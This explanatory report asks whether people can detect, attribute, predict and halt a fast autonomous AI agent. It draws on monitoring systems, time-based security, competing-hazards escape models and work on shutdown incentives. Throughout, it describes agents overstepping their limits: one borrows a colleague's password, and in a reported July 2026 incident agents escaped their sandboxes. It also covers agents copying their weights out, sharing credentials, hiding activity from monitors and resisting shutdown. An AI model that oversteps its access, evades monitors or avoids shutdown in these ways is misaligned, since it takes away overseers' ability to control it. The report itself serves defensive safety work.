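# Can human investigators detect, predict and stop a fast autonomous AI agent?

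## What stopping an autonomous agent involves

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own actions and carries them out through software tools, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents for research, software engineering and customer service, sometimes on tasks that last for days. An agent can work around the clock, and its owner can run many copies of it. Can people notice when such an agent exceeds its limits, work out what it will do next, and halt it before it does serious harm? The question became practical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

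In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company tells an agent on Friday evening to speed up a slow set of software tests by Monday. The agent runs on the company's own computers. At 23:40 on Saturday, it needs a server it has no permission to use, so it finds a colleague's password in an old log file, logs in as the colleague and continues working. Nothing breaks, and nobody is at work. To stop the agent, somebody has to notice the login, find out that an agent made it and not the colleague, guess what the agent will do with its new access, decide whether that risk justifies losing a weekend's work, halt the agent, and make sure that nothing it started is still running.

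### How an agent works

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, which on its own can only take in text and produce text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, gives the example of sending an email. The model only produces a request to send it, and an ordinary program that holds the account carries out the request. Engineers call that program the harness, the term in the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), or count it as part of the "scaffolding", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does. The harness passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the results back to the model as text.

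*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. It perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the consequences and starts again, until it reaches its goal or exhausts a budget of time, money or tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes). On Saturday night, the agent tried to log in to the server and was refused, so on the next turn of the loop it searched for another way in. An agent's action space is the set of tools, permissions and systems available to it at a given moment. The password enlarged that space, though no person had decided to enlarge it.

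A run is one instance of an agent working on one task from start to end. Its transcript is the stored record of the actions, the tools' outputs and, where the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes between reading its input and acting. Models reason in writing because they perform better that way. It also helps defenders, since a person or a second model can read the reasoning and may find the plan to use the password stated in it. Perez reports that researchers in the field regard this access to the model's reasoning as fragile, so it would be unwise to count on it.

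An agent that plans over a long horizon works toward a goal many turns of the loop away. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, requires only that a system can reliably make three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, but a weekend's work can take thousands. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe an agent that gathers information, splits the main goal into subgoals, hands some of these to subagents that make their own plans, and readjusts when it meets an obstacle. A person could review every step, but according to the paper, most software engineers step in only if the end result is unsatisfactory. Even reviewing every step may not be enough, because in one of Perez's scenarios an assistant drifts out of its task one reasonable step at a time, and no single step would justify a halt.

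Stopping an agent may also mean stopping many copies of it. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights ordinarily stay the same during a run, so many runs can use them at once. Runs differ in the text each has accumulated, including its task, results and notes. A developer with enough chips can start the thousandth run as easily as the first. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in the July 2026 case. Copies also start with the same dispositions, so if one borrows passwords, the others probably will too.

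### The defender's steps

Computer security has a settled routine for responding to intrusions. NIST, the US standards institute, divides it into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, and recovery. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts this routine to AI systems that operate outside human control. Because an agent may still be choosing its next move, predicting that move and deciding how to respond become separate steps, so responders detect the agent, attribute its activity to a source, predict, decide, stop it, and verify that nothing is still running.

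Detection starts with a monitor, which is software that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. The monitor is often another AI model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has used this kind of monitor in its tests. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a second model reviews what the agent does, with or without seeing its reasoning, and flags an agent that is pursuing a task other than the one it was given. A cheaper kind of monitor looks for unusual behaviour without interpreting the agent's actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends this approach, in which the monitor learns which tools an agent normally uses in a given job, how often and at what cost, and flags departures from that pattern.

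OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which read the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the agent keeps working for an hour after the system first raises a concern. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Many companies that use agents will have something more modest, perhaps one on-call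 engineer and an odd-login alert that looks like any other. Detection time runs from the agent's first out-of-bounds action until a responsible person or system recognises it, and at night the engineer may be asleep for much of that time.

Next a security analyst has to establish who did it. The server's log shows the colleague's name, but the analyst must identify the agent that acted under that name, the particular run, and the person who started it. Arbel and colleagues call this question "Which AI Did It?" and divide it into tying an action to a responsible human and telling one AI agent from another. In their hypothetical case, agents from several companies cooperate to improve a household's internet connection and end up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The FBI arrives three months later, by which time some of the agents no longer exist. This is why *SoK*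 advises responders to preserve the session's state while they revoke the agent's access. If they wipe the machine first, they may destroy the only record of what the agent was doing.

A profiler might help predict the agent's next move. Profiling means inferring an actor's identity, motives or next actions from its past behaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires motive, capability and weak control together. For an AI model, they ask whether it pursues aims that people did not intend, whether it could act on them, and whether it could keep doing so under monitoring. They multiply the three factors, so a model that scores near zero on any one scores low overall. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes much the same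 scheme in detectives' terms, as means, motive and opportunity. Huang and colleagues want this assessment done early because loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when intervention may come too late.

How much access the engineer should cut off on Saturday night depends partly on the agent's motive. An agent that took the password only to finish its tests will probably use only that one server. If the agent tends towards what Huang and colleagues call power-seeking, it may look for the next password, and the engineer should then cut off much more than a single account. The engineer cannot tell the two apart from one login, but knowing how the same model behaved in thousands of earlier runs might help. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a profiler is probably an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the aims that people intended. OpenAI lists alignment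 staff among the specialists that such incidents can require.

The on-call engineer may know exactly how to halt a run and still lack the authority, especially if the run belongs to another team. Perez thinks the neglected half of the problem is settling who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. Officials have some powers too, but these are too slow for an incident at 23:40 on a Saturday, when the decision stays with whoever is on call. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure, but Perez reads it as giving no public authority any power over the button. The European Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. National authorities can require an operator to correct or withdraw a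 non-compliant system within fifteen working days at most. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that has not become law, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to stop a running system.

The methods for stopping an agent can be quite crude. Perez points out that the harness is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection work on it whatever the model writes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. *SoK* suggests milder measures for doubtful cases, such as restricting the agent to simulated actions or requiring a person to approve each action.

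*AIR* (2026) proposes building incident response into the agent's loop. After every step, the system checks for signs of an incident, and if it finds one, the agent carries out the repair with its own tools. This is fast, but it depends on the agent's cooperation, and Perez argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around. An automatic stop halts a system on a preset trigger without waiting for a human decision. This shortens the reaction time, from recognition until the agent can no longer act, the most. OpenAI is working on an automatic stop for evaluations in which the paged staff do not respond.

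Tasks that an agent has set up can continue after it is halted. The agent in the example may have scheduled a script for four in the morning that uses the colleague's password and runs without a model. Perez says a clean stop has to close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralising the threat. A contained system may have left dormant copies elsewhere, so lifting containment too soon could let the incident start again. Investigators settle such matters by reconstructing what an agent did, why, and what it still controls. Those from outside the company depend on what it lets them see. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR obtained access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including raw chains of thought.

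### Whose machines the agent runs on

In the Saturday case the agent runs on its developer's machines, which is the best situation for a defender. The developer has the weights, the harness, the accounts and the transcripts, and an engineer can end the run by stopping a process. The main danger is that the developer may not know about a run. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, and such agents could be running on the developer's own computers.

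Suppose instead that the password had opened a server at another firm, while the agent itself still ran at the AI company. The firm can end the intrusion by changing its passwords and blocking the connection, but the agent remains free to try somewhere else. The AI company could end the run at once if it knew about the break-in. The evidence is also split, with traces of the break-in at the firm and the transcript at the AI company. Commercial agents often involve still more parties, and Perez observes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. This setting mainly adds delay, since the firm and the AI company have to find each other before the AI company can end the run.

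Stopping an agent is much harder if its weights run on machines that nobody responsible controls. Ending a run leaves the weights on disk, and anyone with access to them can start another. Removing the model means deleting every copy of the weights, so somebody must know where they all are, and copying a file leaves no mark on the original. A complete working replica, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it, also includes the application code and the environment in which the code runs. These are ordinary software and far easier to replace than the weights, which take a training run to produce.

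It is unclear what counts as shutting an agent down. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the agent is the set of weights, the instance or the single conversation. Ending one run of a model ends the agent if that run has its own goal, but if all the runs share the same goals, the others will continue to pursue them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that this will not have the intended effect if the agent is something other than the weights.

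*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent inside a large laboratory spends several weeks copying its weights to outside machines. Researchers notice missing computing power and try to isolate the system, but several outside copies are already running, so even a perfect halt would stop only the agent inside the laboratory. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a computing cluster that nobody monitors. If only a small group had obtained the weights, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but confirming that no one had made another copy would be extremely difficult. Gruetzemacher, following the *International AI Safety Report*, uses "loss of control" only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

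## Theory of the race between agent and defender

When the agent in the invented case logs in with a colleague's password at 23:40, it starts a race against an engineer who is asleep. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this kind of race decades before anyone built such an agent. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, argued that people can lose control of a machine because they act too slowly, even if the machine is no more intelligent than they are. They may be able to understand everything the machine does, but only after it has finished. Wiener compared them to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car.

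Wiener argued that human action depends on feedback, so a person may be unable to stop a machine even with the means to do so. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to press it if the machine handles its data too fast for him to follow. Wiener also described a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. Even a slow factory can bankrupt its owner this way if it runs for longer than he takes to notice the problem.

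Grace, Young and Hart (2024) set out the modern version in steps in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*. AI may make events move faster, and people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. Events could therefore become too fast for people to participate meaningfully, and a future that people do not steer will probably be bad for them. The argument covers the pace of technological and social change as well as the speed of individual AI systems. Grace, Young and Hart also list objections, including that AI will speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. This objection matters most for the defender of a computer network, because an automated monitor can also work at machine speed.

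### Three kinds of speed

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch asks readers to imagine AI systems that act ten million times faster than humans, a figure based on comparing transistors with brain cells. To such systems, people would look as still as plants. Several readers replied that a whole AI system cannot run that much faster than a brain, though one found a hundredfold difference plausible. Others pointed out that a fast thinker must still wait for machinery to move and for people to answer. One reader answered that the need to wait gives an advantage to AI systems that can do without people.

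The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate the time an agent takes per action, the number of runs working in parallel, and the calendar time the agent needs to reach its goal. Suppose a model takes ten hours to speed up the tests, with one hour spent thinking and nine spent waiting for tests to finish. A model that thinks ten times faster would take nine hours and six minutes. A hundred copies could try a hundred changes at once, but they would save little time if each change depended on the result of the previous one.

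The defender has only as much calendar time as the agent needs to cause harm. Faster actions and extra copies make the agent more dangerous to the extent that they shorten this time, which depends on the task. They shorten it a lot when the agent has many independent things to try and each takes a second, but very little when it must wait days for someone to open an email.

### Protection, detection and reaction

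Computer security has a simple rule for this race. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, built an approach to defence around time, and by his account in Times Higher Education he worked out the idea with a colleague on bar napkins in Warsaw. A system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is protection time, D is detection time and R is reaction time. For an agent, protection time runs from its first out-of-bounds action until it does serious harm.

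Suppose the agent will copy the company's customer records to an outside server 90 minutes after the login unless somebody stops it. With no monitor, somebody notices at eight on Sunday morning, 500 minutes after the login, and needs 45 minutes to understand the problem and halt the run. The table shows what happens when the company improves its defences or the agent gets faster. All the figures are invented.

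| Situation | Protection (min) | Detection (min) | Reaction (min) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 90 | 500 | 45 | 455 minutes too late |
| A monitor pages the engineer | 90 | 5 | 45 | 40 minutes to spare |
| Same defence, agent three times as fast | 30 | 5 | 45 | 20 minutes too late |
| Fast agent, monitor with automatic stop | 30 | 5 | 1 | 24 minutes to spare |
| Fast agent, paged engineer, records behind a further barrier | 120 | 5 | 45 | 70 minutes to spare |

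The monitor shortens detection time, and the automatic stop shortens reaction time. Containment lengthens protection time. In the last row, it lets a person who needs 45 minutes stop in time an agent that would otherwise need only 30 minutes to do harm. People mostly affect reaction time. They are slow, but they can also judge whether the alarm is real. OpenAI's targets allow an hour for alert and response, which is short enough only if the agent needs more than an hour to do harm after the system raises a concern.

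Automating the response shortens some delays more than others. In tests of *AIR*, which builds incident response into the agent's loop, checking for an incident took a small fraction of the agent's running time. Containing the incident and restoring the environment typically took about as long as the agent's work. A defender may therefore do better to cut off access automatically and leave repairs until later.

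The barrier's position relative to the alarm also matters. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on protecting buildings, counts an intruder's delay from the first point of detection and advises that the total should equal the guards' response time. A thick outer wall without an alarm gives the guards no extra time, because nobody has called them while the intruder cuts through. Similarly, an obstacle helps the company little if the agent overcomes it before the monitor raises an alert.

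The most thorough form of containment makes the agent wait for the defender. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes software and might do harm before anyone can take it down. It proposes that none of the agent's code be used until it passes a review, so the relevant delay is the time the review takes rather than the time a person takes to respond to an alarm. If a problem emerges after the review, the developer traces and withdraws everything the agent has contributed since the last clean point. The drawback, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes, is that effective oversight can undermine the ability to operate autonomously, which is the reason for using agents at all.

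In a later article, Schwartau set protection time to zero for computer networks, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold against a new attack. The exposure is then detection time plus reaction time, D + R. If a network detects an intruder in ten seconds, and staff take two minutes to get the message, five to reach a computer and two to fix the problem, the intruder has nine minutes and ten seconds. The owner then has to ask how much damage somebody could do in that time. Setting protection time to zero is probably the right starting point for agents too, since a barrier that held against last year's model may not hold against this year's.

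People can lose the race at any of its stages. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, describe an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own plane in 2014 and told ground control, which cut detection time sharply. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02, and the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not fly before 8:00. In ordinary computer intrusions, detection was often the slow part. Farhang and Grossklags found that 150 publicly reported breaches up to 2016 took about 198 days to discover on average. In the four cases with exact figures for both discovery and theft, the thieves had taken the data before anyone noticed. These data are old and cover human attackers, who succeeded without being especially fast.

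Average times are a poor guide to whether a defence will work. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the agent under a realistic workload, including many simultaneous runs. If an agent usually needs 90 minutes to find a way through but occasionally needs only 20, an engineer who takes 45 minutes to react will sometimes be too late. Stopping the source late can still prevent further damage, although it does not undo earlier damage (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

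### Escape as a matter of chance

The rule in minutes treats protection time as known, but an agent that keeps running into obstacles may get past one on the third try or the three-hundredth. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, therefore counts attempts and assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of each. The run ends if the agent completes its task by permitted means, stops voluntarily by declaring the task infeasible or asking a person for help, is stopped by a monitor, or escapes. Escape in this model means only that one of the agent's actions takes effect outside the permitted set. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to a limit of K attempts. A hazard is the probability that the run ends in a particular way at the next attempt, given that it has lasted that long. The hazards compete because whichever ending comes first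 rules out the others.

Consider a task that the agent cannot complete legitimately. At each attempt it escapes with probability e, stops voluntarily with probability g, and is subject to an external stop with probability d (a probability, unlike the detection time D above). The chance that the run ends at any given attempt is h = e + g + d. To escape at attempt t, the agent must first get through t − 1 attempts without any ending, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and then escape, which has probability e. Adding up these chances over K attempts gives

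probability of escape within K attempts = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K).

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt (e = 0.01) and may make 100 attempts. If it never gives up and nothing stops it, it escapes with a probability of about 63%. A monitor with only a 4% chance of stopping it at each attempt reduces this to about 20%, because the monitor is four times as likely as an escape to end the run at any given attempt. Allowing more attempts barely changes the result. With the monitor, the probability of escape can never exceed e/h, or one in five, where h is the chance that the run ends at a given attempt, whereas without any stopping it approaches certainty. An unmonitored agent with a 4% chance of giving up at each attempt would be just as safe, provided that the harness let it stop.

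Bouke splits e into the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Training mostly affects the agent's behaviour, while permissions and isolation mostly affect the environment. Halving either chance halves e. In the example with the monitor, this cuts the probability of escape from 20% to about 11%.

The monitor helps much less in short runs because it has little time to act. If the company accepts at most a 5% chance of escape, it can allow the agent five attempts with or without the monitor. If it accepts 20%, it can allow 22 attempts without the monitor and any number with it. A low limit on attempts is therefore a separate safeguard, useful mainly when even a small chance of escape is too much.

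In these calculations, the monitor can also stop the agent at its first attempt, which a sleeping engineer cannot do. Suppose nothing can stop the agent for the first 50 minutes, the combined detection and reaction time of the paged engineer in the table. With e still at 0.01, an agent that makes one attempt a minute has about a 40% chance of escaping before the engineer halts it, and the chance rises to over 99% if it makes an attempt every six seconds. Time per action therefore affects the race by setting how many chances the agent gets before anybody can respond.

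### Many runs, and what they share

A small risk of escape per run can become large across many parallel runs. If 1,200 runs each have a 0.1% chance of escaping and do not influence one another, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. To bring that down to 5%, a developer would need to reduce each run's chance of escaping to about 1 in 23,000. The number 1,200 matches Greenblatt's count of agents in the July 2026 case, but the 0.1% is invented, and those agents were not independent.

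The calculation is of little use unless the runs are independent. Bouke points out that copies of one model facing the same task in the same environment may succeed or fail together even if they never communicate. The chance of at least one escape would stay at 0.1% if all 1,200 runs always succeeded or failed together, but could reach 100% if their escapes overlapped as little as possible. Any single figure for a large group of agents therefore depends on an assumption about how closely their outcomes are linked.

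Communication between agents changes the hazards. Suppose one agent finds a working password and posts it where the others can read it, so that e for each of them jumps from 0.01 to 0.5. With the same monitor, the probability of escape rises from 20% to about 93%. Raftari describes how a shared software store in the OpenAI case preserved messages, credentials and techniques from one run to the next, until the separate runs behaved as a single adaptive process. According to Bouke, the idea that N communicating agents are equivalent to one agent with N times as many attempts is a hypothesis to test, since sharing may also change how often agents stop or finish their tasks.

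The defender can pool information too. With ten independent agents, 100 attempts each, an e of 0.01 and a d of 0.04, the chance that at least one agent escapes is about 89% if the monitor halts only the agent it catches. If catching any one of them halts all ten, the chance is at most about 20%, because an agent must then escape before the monitor catches any member of the group. This works only if the halt reaches every agent before any of them tries again, so a group-wide stop that waits for a person loses much of its benefit.

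The model also assumes constant hazards for convenience. An agent may learn from each blocked attempt, which would raise e, or run out of ideas, which would lower it. The runs may also differ. If half of them have an e of 0.02 and the other half can never escape, the average e still starts at 0.01, but the chance of escape within 100 attempts without a monitor is about 43%, compared with 63% if all runs have an e of 0.01. The average hazard among the remaining runs falls over time because the agents that can escape tend to do so early, even though no individual agent has changed.

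Researchers have run into the same problem in data on how agents fail at ordinary tasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. After Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) then showed that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same apparent decline.

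Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these explanations. In one release of METR's data, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In another release, the result depended on the source of the human time estimates. These results concern failures, not escapes. But the shape of the hazard is unsettled even for failures, which evaluators record by the thousand, so a constant hazard is not a safe assumption for escapes. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations and found none that recorded everything needed to estimate the model's hazards.

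### Whether early warning can replace speed

A slow defender can still win with enough warning. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with UK Foreign Office officials, gives the example of meteorites, which people might detect long before impact. But someone who doesn't see a flash flood coming may survive by reacting quickly. The essay treats rapidity and imperceptibility as two aspects of the same problem. If the engineer had noticed at 22:40 on Saturday that the agent had spent an hour trying to reach a server it was not allowed to use, her 45 minutes of reaction time would have ended 15 minutes before the agent used the password.

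Raftari wants monitors to look for this kind of warning sign, such as repeated failure, probing of boundaries, unexpected outside contact and communication between runs. The system would pause the agent for review when the estimated risk reached a preset level, and stop all related runs at a higher level. This could gain a lot of time, but only if such signs usually come before an escape and do not appear constantly in harmless work. Agents routinely fail and try again, so if a monitor paused them every time, its owner would soon want to turn it off.

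The bigger difficulty is an agent that hides what it is doing. *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that people can be fully aware of a system's power and still see no reason to turn it off, because they have not recognised where it is heading. Hiding usually slows the agent, which helps the defender, but the agent still gains if hiding delays detection by more. Suppose an agent copies the customer records over three days instead of 90 minutes to avoid an alarm. If nobody notices for a week, it still finishes four days before anyone does. In the competing-hazards model, concealment lowers d, the monitor's chance of stopping the agent at each attempt. If d falls from 4% to 1%, the probability of escape within 100 attempts rises from about 20% to about 43%.

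The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise writes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the July intrusion is "not only a question of speed". The panel doubts that today's safeguards will keep working once agents can understand and plan around them. A faster monitor will not help much if the agent knows what the monitor looks for. Containment is less vulnerable to this, because a missing permission blocks the agent even if nobody suspects it. However, an approval step that relies on a reviewer's judgement fails if the agent can deceive the reviewer.

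Concealment also distorts the records that defenders use to set limits. Bouke notes that hidden attempts and escapes make both look rarer than they are. If an agent's true chance of escape is 2% per attempt but half its escapes go unrecorded, defenders will estimate 1% and allow five attempts to keep the total risk below 5%. The real total risk is nearly 10%.

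## Theory of predicting an agent and of its willingness to be stopped

If the engineer had known on Friday evening that the agent would take a colleague's password, she could have cleaned up the log file or refused to start the run, and she would not have to race the agent now. Most monitoring would be unnecessary if a program could read any agent and its task and always report correctly whether the agent would do harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) proved that nobody can write such a program.

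### Why no harm-checker can be perfect

The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. Running the program does not always settle the question, because a program that has not finished after a year may still finish later.

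Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker, which accepts any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program will harm people. For any program T, we can build a second program that first runs T, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that certainly harms people. The second program does harm exactly when T finishes, because it never reaches the harmful step if T runs forever. We could therefore use the checker on the second program to find out whether T halts. Since this works for every T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

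Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program if it would harm people and letting it run otherwise, so perfect containment requires a perfect checker for harm. They assume a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as input. An agent with a command line already comes close to this because it can write and run its own code.

The proof is sound, but it rules out a method that works for all possible programs, and a developer only needs to know about one program. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most that a program of a given size can write before it stops. When they wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states seemed likely to run forever, but nobody had proved that they would. An online collaboration settled all the five-state cases in 2024, although no method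 can settle every case for programs of every size.

The limit also applies only to certain questions. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to alignment, and notes that the theorem concerns behaviour over all inputs. Features of a program's description, such as its number of states, remain decidable. Similarly, a checker may be unable to establish whether the agent will ever misuse the customer records, but it can check whether the agent's list of permissions includes them.

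A checker that may raise false alarms is also possible. The simplest one refuses every program. A more useful one approves only the programs it can prove harmless, so it never approves a harmful program but has to refuse some harmless ones. The theorem does not determine how many. Engineers already prove properties of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think these methods cannot work for a machine built to tackle epidemics or poverty, and nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that can use a command line.

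In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and conclude that developers should design good behaviour into a system instead of checking arbitrary systems afterwards. One of their requirements is that every system stop after a finite number of steps. A harness that ends each run after 1,000 turns already meets this requirement, but the agent can still do harm before it reaches the limit.

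The theorem also does not apply to interrupting an agent. In the proof, the checker must report in advance whether the combined program will ever reach its harmful step, whereas a guard who watches the program run only has to block that step when it comes. If the server will refuse the password on Saturday, the engineer does not need to know on Friday whether the agent will try it. But the guard must still recognise the harmful step and block it before the agent completes it.

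### Foreseeing the outcome without the moves

Even a good predictor may be unable to say what the agent will do next. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not predict its exact moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident that it would succeed as it became stronger.

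In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) writes that an agent may be unpredictable in one domain and predictable outside it. He gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

A profiler can still help even if he can't predict the agent's route. In the Saturday case, a profiler who knows that the agent is trying to speed up the tests may not guess that it will search old log files for a password. But he can guess that it will try to reach the server, and he can put an alarm there. Watching the few places the agent needs to reach takes less foresight than listing every route to them.

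In some ways, however, predicting an agent is harder than predicting a chess program. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves, whereas a profiler has to investigate what a trained model's goals are, and will watch the wrong server if they get the goal wrong. The rules of chess also fix which moves are possible, while the agent gained new options as soon as it found the password.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim about unpredictable moves to people working without machine aid. A developer, unlike Deep Blue's opponents, can run more copies of the same model in a simulation of the situation and count what they do. This gives frequencies rather than exact moves, and the frequencies are only as good as the simulation.

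### Why an agent might avoid being switched off

An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if being shut down would keep it from reaching its goal, even if it has no survival instinct. If somebody halts the agent at midnight, it cannot finish speeding up the tests by Monday, so staying on helps it reach its goal, just as access to the server does. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that the same holds for almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on is what philosophers call an instrumental goal, one that is useful for achieving something else.

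Other reasons may outweigh an agent's reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on could help with one goal and conflict with another, so we can't tell whether the agent would try to avoid shutdown until we know its goals and how much each one counts.

Some researchers have tried to get around this by counting possible goals. Thorstad reconstructs a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about an agent in a situation that its training did not cover. The agent can either shut down or carry on to a state that it can revisit indefinitely. If it gives enough weight to the future, any set of rewards that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the rewards for the two outcomes. When many such states are available, only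 a small minority of the possible sets favour shutdown. If training is equally likely to have instilled any of these sets, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the last assumption, because models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because its training included no albino snakes. In a similar objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent itself will behave.

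These replies refute the idea that nearly every capable agent must resist shutdown. They do not refute the weaker claim that an agent trained mainly to finish tasks has some reason to avoid interruption. Thorstad accepts that some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments.

### The off-switch game

An agent that wants to help people might welcome an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims only to benefit a human but is unsure what she wants. The robot can take an action it has in mind at once, bypassing the switch, or it can turn itself off, or it can propose the action and let her either allow it or press the switch.

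Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch enabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting at once or turning itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

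Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. She now allows the good action with probability 1 − q and the bad one with probability q, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q.

This exceeds 2 only if q is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if the human's chance of error is smaller than its own chance of being wrong about the action. The table shows how quickly this limit on human error falls as the robot becomes more confident.

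| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Robot defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

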